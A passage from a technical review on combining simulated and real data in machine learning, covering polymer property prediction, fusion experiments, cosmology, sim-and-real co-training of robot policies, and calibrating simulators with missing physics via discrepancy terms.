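For refractive index, the fitted floor was practically zero, so in the fit, enough simulations would eventually remove almost all the error. The exponent was only 0.0145, however, which means that ten times as many simulations would lower the error by about 3 percent, and halving it would take about 6 × 10²⁰ times as many. Over the range tested, such a slow decline is hard to distinguish from one that is about to level off.

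The density results show how uncertain a fitted floor can be. The curve in n alone suggests that the error will approach zero. The formula in both n and m, which gave the exchange rate of 221 simulations per measurement, has a floor of 0.0577 at 601 measured polymers. The error at the current 71,068 simulations is 0.0615, so by that formula unlimited simulations would reduce it by only 6 percent.

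A biased simulator can still have a low error floor. The simulations greatly overestimated heat capacity, but adding more of them kept improving the predictions, although more slowly beyond about 10,000. Fine-tuning can correct a consistent overestimate with few measurements. For thermal conductivity, with just 39 measured polymers, the predictions stopped improving at around 10,000 simulations.

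Minami and colleagues also predicted how well polymers mix with solvents, a task in which one experiment was equivalent to about 109 simulations. They trained the network on both sources at once, and each kind of data became more useful as the amount of the other increased. The formula for fine-tuning implies the opposite, so a ratio obtained with one training method may not hold for another.

Yoshida, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Omics-scale polymer computational database transferable to real-world artificial intelligence applications*. Their database, PolyOmics, holds simulated properties of more than 100,000 polymers and took about four years to compute on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. They pretrained on each of 43 simulated properties and fine-tuned on each of 61 measured ones, for a total of 2,623 pairs. About 24 percent of the pairs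 (635) showed what they call significant scaling, and fewer than 7 percent showed clear negative transfer. In the remaining pairs, roughly 70 percent, the simulations made no clear difference by these criteria.

The 24 percent success rate is less disappointing given that most of the pairs combined two different properties. In the 13 cases where the simulated and measured properties were the same, pretraining consistently beat training on measurements alone. Some of the other successes make physical sense. For example, the simulated size of a coiled polymer chain helped predict the stress at which the material yields. This stress depends on how the chains entangle, and the simulations can't compute it directly because the process is too large and slow.

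The test for scaling was fairly lenient. Yoshida and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor to the error, computed the area under the curve between 100 and 100,000 simulations, and counted the pair as scaling if this area was at least 5 percent smaller than the area under the real-only baseline. A flat curve 5 percent below the baseline would pass. Passing the test therefore shows that pretraining helped on average over this range, but not that further simulations would help more. For density, refractive index and glass transition temperature, the estimated exponents ranged from 0.011 to 0.438, so ten times as many simulations would remove between 2.5 and 64 percent of the error above the floor.

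All of these errors are for polymers that someone has made and measured. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check the predictions for other polymers, although exploring unknown polymers is a main purpose of the database.

### Correcting a fusion simulator with seven experiments

At the National Ignition Facility in California, lasers compress a millimetre-sized capsule of hydrogen fuel until its nuclei fuse. Each experiment, or shot, is so expensive that Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2021) had only ten for *Suppressing simulation bias in multi-modal data using transfer learning*. Nine inputs described the design of each shot. The outputs were ten numbers, such as the temperature and the neutron yield, and an X-ray image of the hot centre. They also had more than 92,000 simulator runs, all two-dimensional because a single three-dimensional run would have taken about a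 million processor-hours.

The network's main parts were an encoder that compressed the image and the ten numbers into 32 values, a decoder that turned these back into the outputs, and a forward model that predicted the 32 values from the nine inputs. After pretraining, the researchers tried retraining different parts. When they retrained the last layer of the forward model, or the encoder, decoder and forward model in turn, they could make only small corrections before predictions for new shots got worse. Retraining only the innermost layer of the decoder, which affects the image and the numbers together, worked best. They ran 100 training steps, compared with 200,000 in pretraining, and used a lower learning rate.

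They retrained on seven shots, predicted the other three, and repeated this for 500 random splits. The fine-tuned network predicted eight of the ten numbers more accurately than the simulation-trained network did. For the numbers with the largest corrections, the squared error relative to measurement error fell by a factor of two to six. The predicted images also improved, because the simulations had made the hot spots too elongated and fine-tuning made them rounder. But two of the real hot spots were stretched diagonally, a shape that the two-dimensional simulator could not produce, and the fine-tuned network did not produce it either.

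To see more clearly what seven shots can correct, Kustowski and colleagues created 1,000 artificial experiments by changing two physical settings in the simulation-trained network, then fine-tuned a new network on seven of them. The correction removed the average shift between simulation and "experiment" throughout the simulated range, even far from the seven training points. It did not reduce the scatter, the part of the error that varied with the other inputs. Fine-tuning had in effect applied one general correction everywhere. This works well when the discrepancy is similar everywhere, but the test couldn't show whether that is true of real shots.

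The researchers also tried a simpler correction, a linear map from simulated to real outputs, which made eight of the ten numbers worse than no correction. This comparison is less convincing because the map had to relate 14 quantities to one another using seven shots, so it could easily fit noise. Adding one constant to each output would be a stronger baseline, since the artificial test suggests that fine-tuning mostly corrected an average shift. The researchers also didn't train a network on measurements alone, because they considered ten shots too few for a network with nine inputs. The results therefore show that measurements improved a simulation-trained network, but they don't show how much the simulations improved predictions over using measurements alone.

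The reported accuracy is probably somewhat optimistic too, because the researchers used the same cross-validation to choose the number of training steps and other settings. The 500 splits also provide no more information than the ten shots they are drawn from, and only 120 different splits are possible. In *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion* (2021), a second study from the same laboratory, the fine-tuned model was again more accurate than the simulation on every quantity of interest, with seven shots set aside for validation. Neither study tested the harder problem of using earlier shots that did not ignite to predict one that does.

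### When new physics looks like old physics

Pretraining can also make it harder to learn an effect that the simulator leaves out. In *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025) tested this in cosmology, using simulations for both pretraining and fine-tuning. The study therefore does not directly measure the gap between simulation and reality, but the researchers knew the true answer for every simulated universe and exactly what physics the pretraining simulations lacked.

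They pretrained a network on 22,000 simulations of the standard cosmological model. The input was the power spectrum of matter, which measures how strongly matter clumps at different scales, and the outputs were five parameters of the universe, including σ8, the overall strength of clumping. They then fine-tuned the network on smaller sets of simulations with added physics, such as neutrinos with mass or a modified law of gravity. With neutrinos, the pretrained network reached a given total error with almost ten times fewer of the new simulations. *Transfer learning for multifidelity simulation based inference* also transferred from simulation to simulation, pretraining on simulations of dark matter and fine-tuning on ones that include gas and take more computation. It reports needing between 8 and 15 times fewer of the simulations with gas.

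The results for the new physics itself were less favourable than the total error suggests. With the ordinary power spectrum, pretraining gave little or no benefit for neutrino mass or σ8, and the savings came from other parameters. Krishnaraj and colleagues also used the marked power spectrum, a variant that is much more sensitive to neutrino mass. With this variant and few new simulations, pretraining made the estimates of both neutrino mass and σ8 noticeably worse, although the total error still improved.

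This happens because massive neutrinos reduce clumping at small scales, as a lower σ8 does. In an invented example, σ8 is 0.80, but neutrinos reduce small-scale clumping to the level that a universe without neutrino mass would have at a σ8 of 0.75. A network pretrained without neutrino mass has learned to estimate σ8 from small scales, so it predicts 0.75. It has to learn to estimate σ8 from larger scales, where neutrinos have no effect in this example, and to estimate neutrino mass from the difference between the small-scale and large-scale estimates. If fine-tuning stops when the network gives both estimates equal weight, it predicts a σ8 of 0.775. A network trained from scratch doesn't have to unlearn the earlier association.

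An analysis of which inputs the network relied on supports this explanation. More small-scale power raised the network's estimate of σ8 after pretraining but lowered it after fine-tuning on 50 neutrino simulations. The fine-tuned network also relied more on larger scales. Krishnaraj and colleagues say the network had to "unlearn" the earlier relationship. The same confusion occurred in the falling-ball example, where lowering g had an effect similar to air resistance.

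The design of the network affected how much harm this did. The best version had spare outputs that were ignored during pretraining and later used for the new parameters. Adding new outputs only during fine-tuning worked less well. The worst version froze the pretrained network and trained a second network on ten values from the frozen network's last hidden layer. With enough new simulations, even its total error was higher than without pretraining, because the frozen layers had been trained on standard cosmology and could not adapt. With fewer than 100 new simulations, it did about as well as the others.

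### What separates gain from loss

Accurate source data are not enough, because the relationship between inputs and outputs must also carry over to the target task. Minami and colleagues pretrained a network on the measured thermal conductivity of inorganic materials and fine-tuned it to predict electrical conductivity. The two are closely linked in metals because free electrons carry both heat and charge. More thermal data steadily improved predictions for materials that follow this rule but made no difference for those that depart from it, even though all the data were real measurements. The relationship largely carried over for Florida weather but not for a lake shaped like a martini glass, and neutrino mass changed the meaning of a signal that a pretrained network already used.

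A simulator with poor absolute accuracy can still be useful if its errors are simple enough to correct with the available measurements. In the solvent study, the polymer classes that gained most were usually those the simulator predicted well, but polystyrenes and polyesters gained strongly despite poor simulations. Cellulose-based polymers and polyacrylamides showed almost no gain, but they had only 55 and 29 measurements, too few to tell whether the simulator had failed or the measurements were inadequate.

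Fine-tuning on very few real records can correct little beyond an average shift, but when there are very many, a poor starting point can make predictions worse. *Towards Reusable Surrogate Models* (2021) trained networks to replace engineering calculations on trusses. Transferring a network from one design to another usually helped, and helped most with medium-sized training sets. The one exception was the largest training set for one design, where transfer increased the error by 13.7 percent.

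This also helps to explain why freezing most of a network worked for fusion but failed in cosmology. Seven shots are too few to reliably adjust thousands of weights, so restricting the changes kept the model from fitting noise. In cosmology, the hundreds of new simulations could have supported a larger change, but the frozen layers prevented it. The share of the network that should be retrained grows with the number of real records and the size of the simulator's error.

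As in the ten-depth lake example, an average can hide a loss of accuracy, so a real-only comparison should report each output and each range of conditions separately. For outputs or conditions with no real records, modellers can pretrain the same network on several plausible versions of the simulator and fine-tune each copy on the same available records. In Jia and colleagues' tests, a network pretrained on a lake with dark water began with much larger errors between 6 and 12 metres than networks pretrained on clearer lakes, and fine-tuning on about 160 real readings removed the difference. If the predictions still disagree after fine-tuning, the records aren't enough to determine the correct prediction. Agreement is weaker evidence that the records are enough, because every version of the simulator may leave out the same process.

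## Training robots on simulated and real demonstrations together

Co-training keeps simulated data in the training objective until the end, whereas fine-tuning lets a network depart from what it learned in simulation once it trains on real data. Some of the most direct tests of co-training come from robotics, where researchers can count how often a trained robot succeeds at a task.

In imitation learning, a person steers a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movement that followed each one. This recording is called a demonstration. A neural network, called the policy, then learns to predict the movements from the images. Real demonstrations take many hours of human work. A simulator can generate thousands, but its images and physics are both somewhat wrong.

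The training program draws each example from the simulated demonstrations with probability α and from the real ones otherwise. On average, this minimises the same weighted loss as before, α·L(simulated) + (1 − α)·L(real), where each L is now the policy's average error in predicting the recorded movements. Pooling 2,000 simulated and 50 real demonstrations gives α = 0.976. Setting α to zero avoids the simulator's errors, but a policy trained on only 10 real demonstrations tends to memorise them and fail when an object starts somewhere else.

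Most of the experiments here use a diffusion policy. During training, the program adds random noise to a recorded movement, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy movement and the camera images. To generate a movement, the trained policy starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. If the demonstrations contain two responses to the same situation, a diffusion policy can reproduce either one instead of averaging them.

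### Pushing a T-shaped block

Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, studied a single task in depth. A robot arm uses a vertical rod to slide a T-shaped block across a table until the block reaches a marked position and angle. The policy receives images from two cameras and the position of the rod. A person steered the robot to produce the real demonstrations, and a planning program that neglects the block's momentum computed the simulated ones. Unlike the person's pushes, the program's were close to optimal, so the two sets of demonstrations also differed in style.

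The researchers combined 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations with 500 or 2,000 simulated ones, tried several values of α, and tested each policy from the same 20 starting positions. With 10 real demonstrations, the policy trained on real data alone succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and the best co-trained policy succeeded in 14. With 50, the real-only policy succeeded in 10 trials and the best co-trained policy in 19. In both cases, every mixture they tried beat real data alone. With 150 real demonstrations, the real-only policy succeeded in all 20 trials, and co-training brought no gain.

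By interpolation, a policy trained only on real demonstrations would need about 80 to 90 of them to succeed in 14 of 20 trials, so adding the simulations to 10 real demonstrations helped about as much as adding 70 to 80 more real ones. This estimate is rough because a score of 14 out of 20 has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The perfect score with 150 demonstrations is also uncertain, since a robot with a true success rate of 86 percent would complete 20 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. That test therefore could not have detected a small gain.

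Wei and colleagues built a second simulator to stand in for reality, which let them test each policy up to 200 times. It had different physics and lighting, and a person steered its demonstrations. Co-training helped even with 150 demonstrations from the stand-in reality, although it helped less than on the real robot when demonstrations were scarcer. The best α was higher than on the real robot, probably because the first simulator differed less from the second than from the real table. The theory for averages also gives a simulator more weight when its bias is smaller.

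As the number of simulated demonstrations grew to 4,000, the success rate rose and then levelled off. Adding demonstrations from the stand-in reality raised the level it reached. The policy's errors on held-out demonstrations from that stand-in roughly followed power laws in S, the number of simulated demonstrations, and T, the number from the stand-in reality:

training-type loss ∝ S^(−0.332) · T^(−0.397)

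squared movement error ∝ S^(−0.285) · T^(−0.587)

Doubling the number of simulated demonstrations therefore cuts the squared movement error by 18 percent, while doubling the number from the stand-in reality cuts it by 33 percent. With 2,000 simulated demonstrations and 50 from the stand-in reality, adding one from the stand-in reality lowers the error as much as adding 82 simulated ones. With 500 simulated demonstrations and the same 50 from the stand-in reality, it lowers the error as much as adding 21 simulated ones.

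Neither formula includes a minimum error above zero, so both imply that enough simulation would remove all the error. But the success rate levelled off, and the movement error also seemed to flatten slightly at the largest values of S. A small average error doesn't guarantee success, since one badly placed push can make a trial fail.

To explain the plateau, Wei and colleagues looked up the training examples most similar to each movement that a co-trained policy made. The policy had learned from ten times as many simulated as real demonstrations, yet on the real robot most of its movements resembled real examples. Simulated examples were the closest match mainly in situations that the real demonstrations had missed. Wei and colleagues suggest that once simulation has filled those gaps, more of it adds little. With only 10 real demonstrations, the policy also has too little evidence of how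 the real block responds to a push.

### Mixing compared with fine-tuning

On both the real robot and the simulated stand-in, training on simulated and real data together (co-training) worked better than pretraining on simulation and then fine-tuning on real data. Fine-tuning a co-trained policy brought no consistent improvement. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, made the same comparison on three other tasks, also with a second simulator in place of the real world. Success rates were 92.5 percent with co-training and 77 percent with fine-tuning for assembling a nut, 49.5 and 21.5 percent for clearing away a mug, and 26 and 22.5 percent for hanging one up.

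Overfitting may be part of the reason, since a long second stage on 50 demonstrations gives a network time to memorise them. Co-training also lets a network learn one response for the simulator and another for reality, because it receives both kinds of example throughout. In sequential training, every pretraining example is simulated, so that stage does not reward the network for distinguishing simulated examples from real ones.

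### When realistic images hurt

Wei and colleagues used their two simulators to test which mismatches matter most, with 2,000 demonstrations from one and 50 from the other, which stood in for reality. Errors in the physics or in the goal of the task did more harm than a shift in the objects' colours. A policy trained on data with exactly the right physics was 15.5 percent better than one trained on data with the usual simplified physics.

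They then made the simulated images match those of the stand-in reality exactly but left the physics wrong, and the success rate fell slightly. The drop disappeared when they gave the policy a label identifying which simulator each example came from. Matching the images improved the policy when the physics was also correct.

Suppose, for example, that for a certain camera image, the rod must move 4 centimetres in the simulator but 6 on the real table, because the real block has more friction. If nothing in the image reveals its source and α is 0.75, a network that minimises squared error will predict 4.5 centimetres. A diffusion policy will choose 4 centimetres three times out of four. Longer training can't help, since both answers are correct for the same image. If a label, or a shadow that the simulator doesn't draw, identifies the source, the network can learn to predict 4 centimetres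 for simulated images and 6 for real ones. It can still learn from the simulated examples how to find the block and which side to push.

Policies trained on ordinary simulated images learned to distinguish simulated from real inputs without a label. Wei and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart using only the internal activations of four co-trained policies. The classifiers were right every time with activations from the part that processes the images, and 74 to 93 percent of the time with activations from the last layer, so the policies had carried this information through to the choice of movement.

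Lei and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed the mass, friction and size of the objects but kept their appearance much the same. On two of their three tasks, co-training worked better when the appearance differed as well, because the visual mismatch helped the policy detect the physical one.

### How much the two sources should share

A policy that separates the two sources completely would learn nothing from simulation. Lei and colleagues derived how a diffusion policy ideally balances them. In the notation used here, the influence of the simulated data on a movement is

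influence = α·p(simulated) / (α·p(simulated) + (1 − α)·p(real))

where p(simulated) and p(real) measure how many examples from each source lie close to the current situation and the movement under consideration. Closeness depends on the network's internal description of the images, which it learns during training.

With α = 0.9, the simulation has no influence if the network encodes simulated and real images so differently that p(simulated) is zero whenever the robot is in the real world. If the network encodes them identically and both sources cover the situation equally well, the influence is 0.9, and the real robot mostly makes simulated movements. If p(simulated) is a twentieth of p(real), the influence is 0.31. In a situation with simulated examples nearby but hardly any real ones, p(real) is tiny and the influence approaches 1, which is the gap-filling that Wei and colleagues observed.

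In an artificial problem with about 30 target examples and 3,000 from the other source, the degree of overlap explained around half of the variation in error, and the mixing weight explained about a fifth. The robot experiments supported this less directly. Policies with more similar internal representations of the two sources usually succeeded more often, except when only the physics differed. When Lei and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the representations apart, average success fell from 52 to 47 percent. In all settings, a small classifier could still tell the sources apart almost perfectly, so even the well-aligned policies still encoded the difference between them.

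The study also tested real robots on three tasks, with 50 real demonstrations and about 3,000 simulated ones per task and 30 trials per policy. Policies trained on real data alone succeeded in 11, 8 and 6 trials, an average of 8.3. The study reports an average of 15.3 for co-training, using the best of three mixing weights for each task. The average across all three weights is 11.6. This is still better than real data alone, but more than half of the reported improvement depends on picking the weight after seeing the results.

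Adding only a source label gave an average of 12.1 across the three weights, and adding only a training term that makes the internal descriptions of real and simulated data more alike gave 11.4. Neither differs much from 11.6. The label may have added little because the real and simulated images already looked different. Using both together raised the average to 15.7, which fits the idea that a policy needs common descriptions of what simulation and reality share, along with a reliable signal of how they differ.

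Lei and colleagues also propose a search range for the mixing weight α. With R real and S simulated demonstrations, and at least five times as many simulated as real, α should lie between 1 − √(R/S) and S/(R + S). For 50 real and 3,000 simulated demonstrations, the range is 0.87 to 0.98. They advise giving real data more weight when the sim-to-real gap is large, but offer no formula for how much more. The extra weight can be large. Wei and colleagues probed one policy trained on 50 real and 2,000 simulated demonstrations with an α of 0.25, whereas the rule suggests 0.84 to 0.98.

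### Kitchens and humanoids

In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the method on six tasks, such as moving objects from a counter to a sink, closing a cabinet door and pouring a ball from a cup. Each task had 50 real demonstrations on a robot arm or 20 on a humanoid. Some of the simulated data came from scenes built to resemble each task, with the same kinds of object and similar camera positions, and the rest came from a large collection of other kitchen and tabletop tasks. Training on real data alone gave an average success rate of 45.3 percent, and adding both kinds of simulated data raised it to 83.2 percent.

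The cabinet door task accounts for a good part of that difference. The real-only policy closed the door in 1 of 10 trials and the co-trained policy in all 10, but this is a small sample. With another 50 real demonstrations, the real-only policy reached 80 percent. Excluding the door task lowers the average improvement from 38 percentage points across all six tasks to 27 across the other five, which is still large.

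Simulation helped most in situations that the real demonstrations left out. In one test, the humanoid had to pick up a cup from the middle of the table, but the real demonstrations only had cups near the edges. Adding simulated demonstrations raised its success rate from 43 to 100 percent. In a test with unfamiliar objects, the rate rose from 10 to 80 percent. The robot arm improved less in both tests.

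On a harder task with four combinations of containers, co-training still helped with 400 real demonstrations. Wei and colleagues had seen no gain at 150, but their policy trained only on real demonstrations already succeeded every time. The number of real demonstrations at which simulation stops helping therefore depends on how hard the task is. In driving, *SimScale* (2025) reports that gains from simulation did not noticeably shrink as the real data grew from 10,000 to 100,000 samples. However, the simulated data grew in proportion, so this doesn't show that a fixed set of simulations stays equally useful when more real data is added.

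The humanoid performed the cup task best when α, the share of training examples drawn from simulation, was 0.99. At 0.999, only one example in a thousand was real, and success fell from 95 to 60 percent. Wei and colleagues saw a similarly abrupt drop as the share of real data approached zero. A very small share of real data can be enough for a policy to learn how reality differs from simulation, but the right share is hard to guess in advance.

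Unlike Wei and colleagues, Maddukuri and colleagues found that more realistic images helped. They used a video-generating model to make their simulated recordings look real. With 20 real and 20 simulated demonstrations, this raised success on the cup task from 48 to 70 percent. With 1,000 simulated demonstrations, success was 95 percent with or without the more realistic images. Adjusting the simulator's physics to match the real robot made no difference.

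The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A cup held in a robot's hand moves with the hand, so errors in the simulated friction hardly change the correct movement, whereas a pushed block turns and slides in ways that depend on friction and the position of its centre of mass. Realistic images are harmful only when the simulator and reality require different movements and the policy can't tell whether it is acting in simulation or reality.

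Simulated demonstrations can also teach the wrong behaviour. On a task that needed both hands, the robot succeeded 15 percent of the time with 50 real demonstrations and 30 percent with 100. Adding 1,000 simulated demonstrations of the same task to the 50 real ones raised the success rate to 50 percent. But when simulated demonstrations of one-handed tasks were added instead, with an α of 0.99, the robot used one hand and almost never succeeded. The label and the image style don't help here, because the added data contain no examples of the two hands working together.

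A single α gives every simulated demonstration the same weight. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how slightly increasing each demonstration's weight would change the probability of movements known to work on the real robot. It then selects demonstrations that are estimated to raise this probability and that differ from those already chosen. On three real tasks, co-training on the selected subset beat co-training on the full pool by 65, 35 and 80 percentage points, so the full pool gave at most 20 percent success on the third task. However, the selection also had the advantage of recordings of an earlier policy's successful real trials, which the full-pool comparison didn't use.

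### Do real demonstrations set the ceiling?

Wei and colleagues concluded that simulated data can't replace real data, because only more real demonstrations raised the plateau. But some 2026 systems do well without any real demonstrations of the task. In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed real rooms from smartphone images and generated 4,800 simulated demonstrations for a humanoid. Policies trained only on these averaged 66.7 percent success on three long tasks, 20 percentage points more than policies trained on real demonstrations in matching conditions.

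The strongest challenge comes from *SimScale* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a robotics paper that shares its title with the driving study. Dai, Lin and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to put a pot on a cooktop, hang a mug on a stand and place a charger in a drawer. For each kind of object, an AI agent studied internet images and wrote a program that generated plausible variants, such as mugs with different bodies and handles. Another agent adapted a single human demonstration, recorded in the simulator, to each variant. Other software then produced thousands of versions with the objects in different positions.

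The robot was trained without any real demonstrations. With 10 variants and 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task, its average score on real objects was 57.6 percent. With 160 variants and 16,000 demonstrations, it scored above 96 percent on every task. Two of the tasks give partial credit. The robot earns 0.5 points if it passes the mug from one hand to the other but fails to hang it, and 0.7 if it opens the drawer but fails to finish the charger task. A score of 96 percent could therefore mean complete success in as few as 92 percent of the mug trials and 87 percent of the charger trials.

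This rules out the general claim that a robot needs real demonstrations to perform well. It doesn't contradict the plateau Wei and colleagues measured with a particular simulator on a task sensitive to its errors. Grasping, hanging and placing tolerate small errors in the physics, as long as the grip is firm and the object ends up in the right place. When all the simulator's errors fall within that tolerance, the maximum success rate can be close to 100 percent even though the simulator is still wrong. The results provide little evidence about cloth, liquids or blocks that slide.

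The comparison with real data also can't show how many real demonstrations the simulations replaced, or whether adding real demonstrations to the simulated ones would have helped. Dai and colleagues trained their real-only policies on 60 demonstrations, 20 for each of three sets of objects, and tested on those three sets plus two more. The simulation-trained policies, with 40 variants per kind of object, scored 30 points higher on average. They also did better on the three sets in the real demonstrations, so unfamiliar objects don't fully explain the gap. But 60 real demonstrations are few compared with 4,000 simulated ones, and the study included neither a larger real-only set nor a policy trained on both sources. The simulation-trained policies also scored above 96 percent, which left little room for improvement.

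Real measurements still helped to build the simulation. Dai and colleagues weighed the parts of their robot because the manufacturer's figures were inaccurate. They also moved the joints of one real arm back and forth at increasing speed for 12 seconds, then adjusted the simulated controller until its response matched. The internet images provided information about the shapes of real objects.

Demonstrations that succeeded in the simulator did not always produce policies that worked on the real robot. For comparison, Dai and colleagues had the AI model GPT-6 Astra write a program to carry out the task with each object. The programs succeeded in more than 95 percent of simulated attempts, but policies trained on their demonstrations failed almost completely on the real robot. The demonstrated movements contained odd pauses and changes of speed, and the robot often handled objects that its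 wrist cameras could not see. The human demonstration was useful because it avoided these faults as well as completing the task.

*HyperSim* includes the comparison that Dai and colleagues left out, though only for one task with 20 trials per policy. The robot had to lift an object out of a deep bin and put it in a neighbouring one, with up to three attempts per trial. A large policy pretrained on other robot data succeeded in 14 trials after training on 35 real demonstrations, in 15 after training on simulation alone, and in 19 after training on both. A smaller policy without pretraining succeeded in 12, 5 and 16 trials respectively. Adding real demonstrations to simulation therefore gained the large policy 4 successes and the smaller one 11, a bigger gain because simulation alone had prepared the smaller policy so poorly.

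## Fitting a simulator's parameters when some physics is missing

When a simulator's equations leave out some physics, calibration can compensate only by changing the parameters θ, as it did with g in the falling-ball example.

How much this matters depends on what the parameter is for. O'Hagan distinguishes tuning parameters, which exist only to make the program fit better, from physical parameters such as g, whose true values people want to know. A wrong value of g is acceptable to an engineer who only needs predictions within the measured range, but not to a physicist who wants to know g or to anyone who needs predictions for new conditions.

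### The simple machine

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied the problem in 2014 with an example small enough to check by hand, which O'Hagan calls the simple machine. The machine turns an effort x into work. Its simulator assumes that work is proportional to effort:

y = βx

Here β is the machine's efficiency, and its true value is 0.65. The real machine also loses some work to friction, and the loss grows with effort:

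real work = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At an effort of 4, the simulator with the true β predicts 2.60 units of work, while the real machine does 2.17. The two agree at very small efforts, so β still has a physical meaning as the slope of the real curve at zero effort.

Calibrating this simulator without a discrepancy term means fitting a straight line through the origin. The table gives the fitted β for three ranges of effort, with standard errors in brackets.

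| Measurements | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With measurements taken between 0.1 and 4, the fitted value is 3 standard errors from the true value of 0.65 when there are 11 measurements and 6.6 when there are 91. More data shrink the stated uncertainty but leave the estimate near 0.565. Neural networks that infer parameters from simulations can be overconfident in the same way.

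Estimates from the range 0.1 to 2 have the least bias because friction matters least there, but they are noisier because measurements at small efforts constrain the slope less. The estimate of 0.656 from 31 measurements was close to the true value by luck.

A common check is to examine the residuals, the differences between the measurements and the fitted simulator. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the residuals form a smooth pattern. In the simple machine, however, the fitted line stays within 0.1 of the real curve between 0.1 and 4, while the standard errors imply measurement noise of about 0.25. Even a test designed for this curve would need more than 200 measurements to detect the discrepancy reliably.

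Fitting each range separately works better here. A physical constant should have the same value in every range, but the fitted β falls from 0.611 in the lowest range to 0.528 in the highest. With 91 measurements in each range, that difference is nearly four standard errors.

When a simulator has several parameters, a fit can estimate some accurately and get others badly wrong. In O'Hagan's second example, an object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator has an initial heating rate, whose true value is 10, and a cooling parameter, whose true value is 0.413. Fitting to 91 measurements at times between 0.4 and 4 gives a nearly correct cooling parameter of 0.401, but a heating rate of 12.8 with a standard error of only 0.19. Fitting to measurements at times between 0.1 and 1 gives a better heating rate, 10.6, but a much worse cooling parameter, 0.159. With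 these estimates, the simulator predicts a maximum temperature of 19.4, when the true maximum is 12.2.

### Adding a discrepancy term

In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed estimating the discrepancy together with the parameters. Their equation is the one from the start of the report, in which a measurement equals simulator output plus discrepancy plus noise. (Their full version also multiplies the simulator's output by an unknown constant.) For the simple machine it becomes

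z = βx + δ(x) + ε

Nobody knows the formula for δ(x), so Kennedy and O'Hagan described it with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. Before any measurements, it assigns higher probability to some curves, usually smooth ones that stay near zero. The measurements then rule out the curves that don't fit, and the remaining ones give a best estimate of δ(x) and the uncertainty in that estimate.

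More exactly, the curve's values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution, and a formula called the kernel sets how closely they are related. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = s²·exp(−(x − x′)² / ℓ²)

where s is the typical size of the discrepancy and ℓ is the distance over which it changes. If ℓ is 1, the discrepancies at two efforts 0.5 apart have a correlation of 0.78, and at efforts 2 apart the correlation is 0.02. A measurement at 1.5 therefore says a lot about the discrepancy at 2 and almost nothing about it at 6. As Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, explain, the uncertainty of a Gaussian process grows with distance from the data.

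Adding the discrepancy term improves predictions inside the measured range. With measurements between 0 and 4, O'Hagan shows that the prediction at an effort of 1.5 gets better as data accumulate, because the discrepancy term supplies the curvature that the straight line lacks. The range of plausible values for β also becomes much wider, and more data no longer narrow it around a wrong value, but it still misses the true value of 0.65. At an effort of 6, more data don't help, and at larger efforts the predictions get worse. Far from the measurements, the estimated discrepancy returns to zero, so the prediction comes only from the calibrated simulator.

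### Why data alone cannot separate them

For any value of β, there is a discrepancy that makes the sum match reality perfectly:

δ(x) = real work − βx

The table shows this for three values of β. The last column gives the prediction at an effort of 20, where a Gaussian process fitted to efforts between 0 and 4 has returned to zero.

| β | δ needed at effort 2 | δ needed at effort 4 | Sum at effort 2 | Sum at effort 4 | Prediction at effort 20 |
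|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.18 | +0.17 | 1.18 | 2.17 | 10 |
| 0.65 | −0.12 | −0.43 | 1.18 | 2.17 | 13 |
| 0.80 | −0.42 | −1.03 | 1.18 | 2.17 | 16 |
| Real machine | | | 1.18 | 2.17 | 6.5 |

No measurement between 0 and 4, however precise, can distinguish the three rows. Statisticians call such a model unidentifiable. Even with unlimited data from that range, an engineer would know the real curve there exactly but still not know β.

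The true β also gives a worse prediction at 20 than 0.50 does, because the lower value partly compensates for the missing friction. Knowing the right parameter therefore improves extrapolation only if the simulator, or a good model of its discrepancy, also describes the missing physics in the range being extrapolated to.

The calculation still returns an estimate of β, because the Gaussian process makes some discrepancies more probable than others. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, list an estimate of 0.535 from 31 measurements between 0.2 and 4, which is further from the truth than the estimate from a plain straight-line fit. One reason is that a process centred on zero favours small discrepancies. With β at 0.535, the discrepancy never exceeds about 0.11, while the true β requires a discrepancy as low as −0.43.

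Adding a discrepancy term has worked better in other tests. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) generates artificial blood-pressure data from a detailed model of the arteries and fits a simpler model that omits one of the resistances. Without a discrepancy term, the error in the fitted resistance and the overestimate of the measurement noise both grew with the amount of missing physics. Comparing the fitted noise with an instrument's known precision is therefore another useful check. With a discrepancy term, the stated ranges contained the true values.

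*Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) reports similar results for several artificial patients, although some ranges were very wide. Fitting one set of discrepancy settings to all the patients reduced the uncertainty by 34 percent for one parameter and 47 percent for the other. This worked because the patients' discrepancies were very similar.

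Whether the range contains the true value depends on how closely the real discrepancy resembles the kind the modeller assumed was likely. The simple machine's friction loss always has the same sign and keeps growing, which is not what one would expect from a process centred on zero.

### What each remedy assumes

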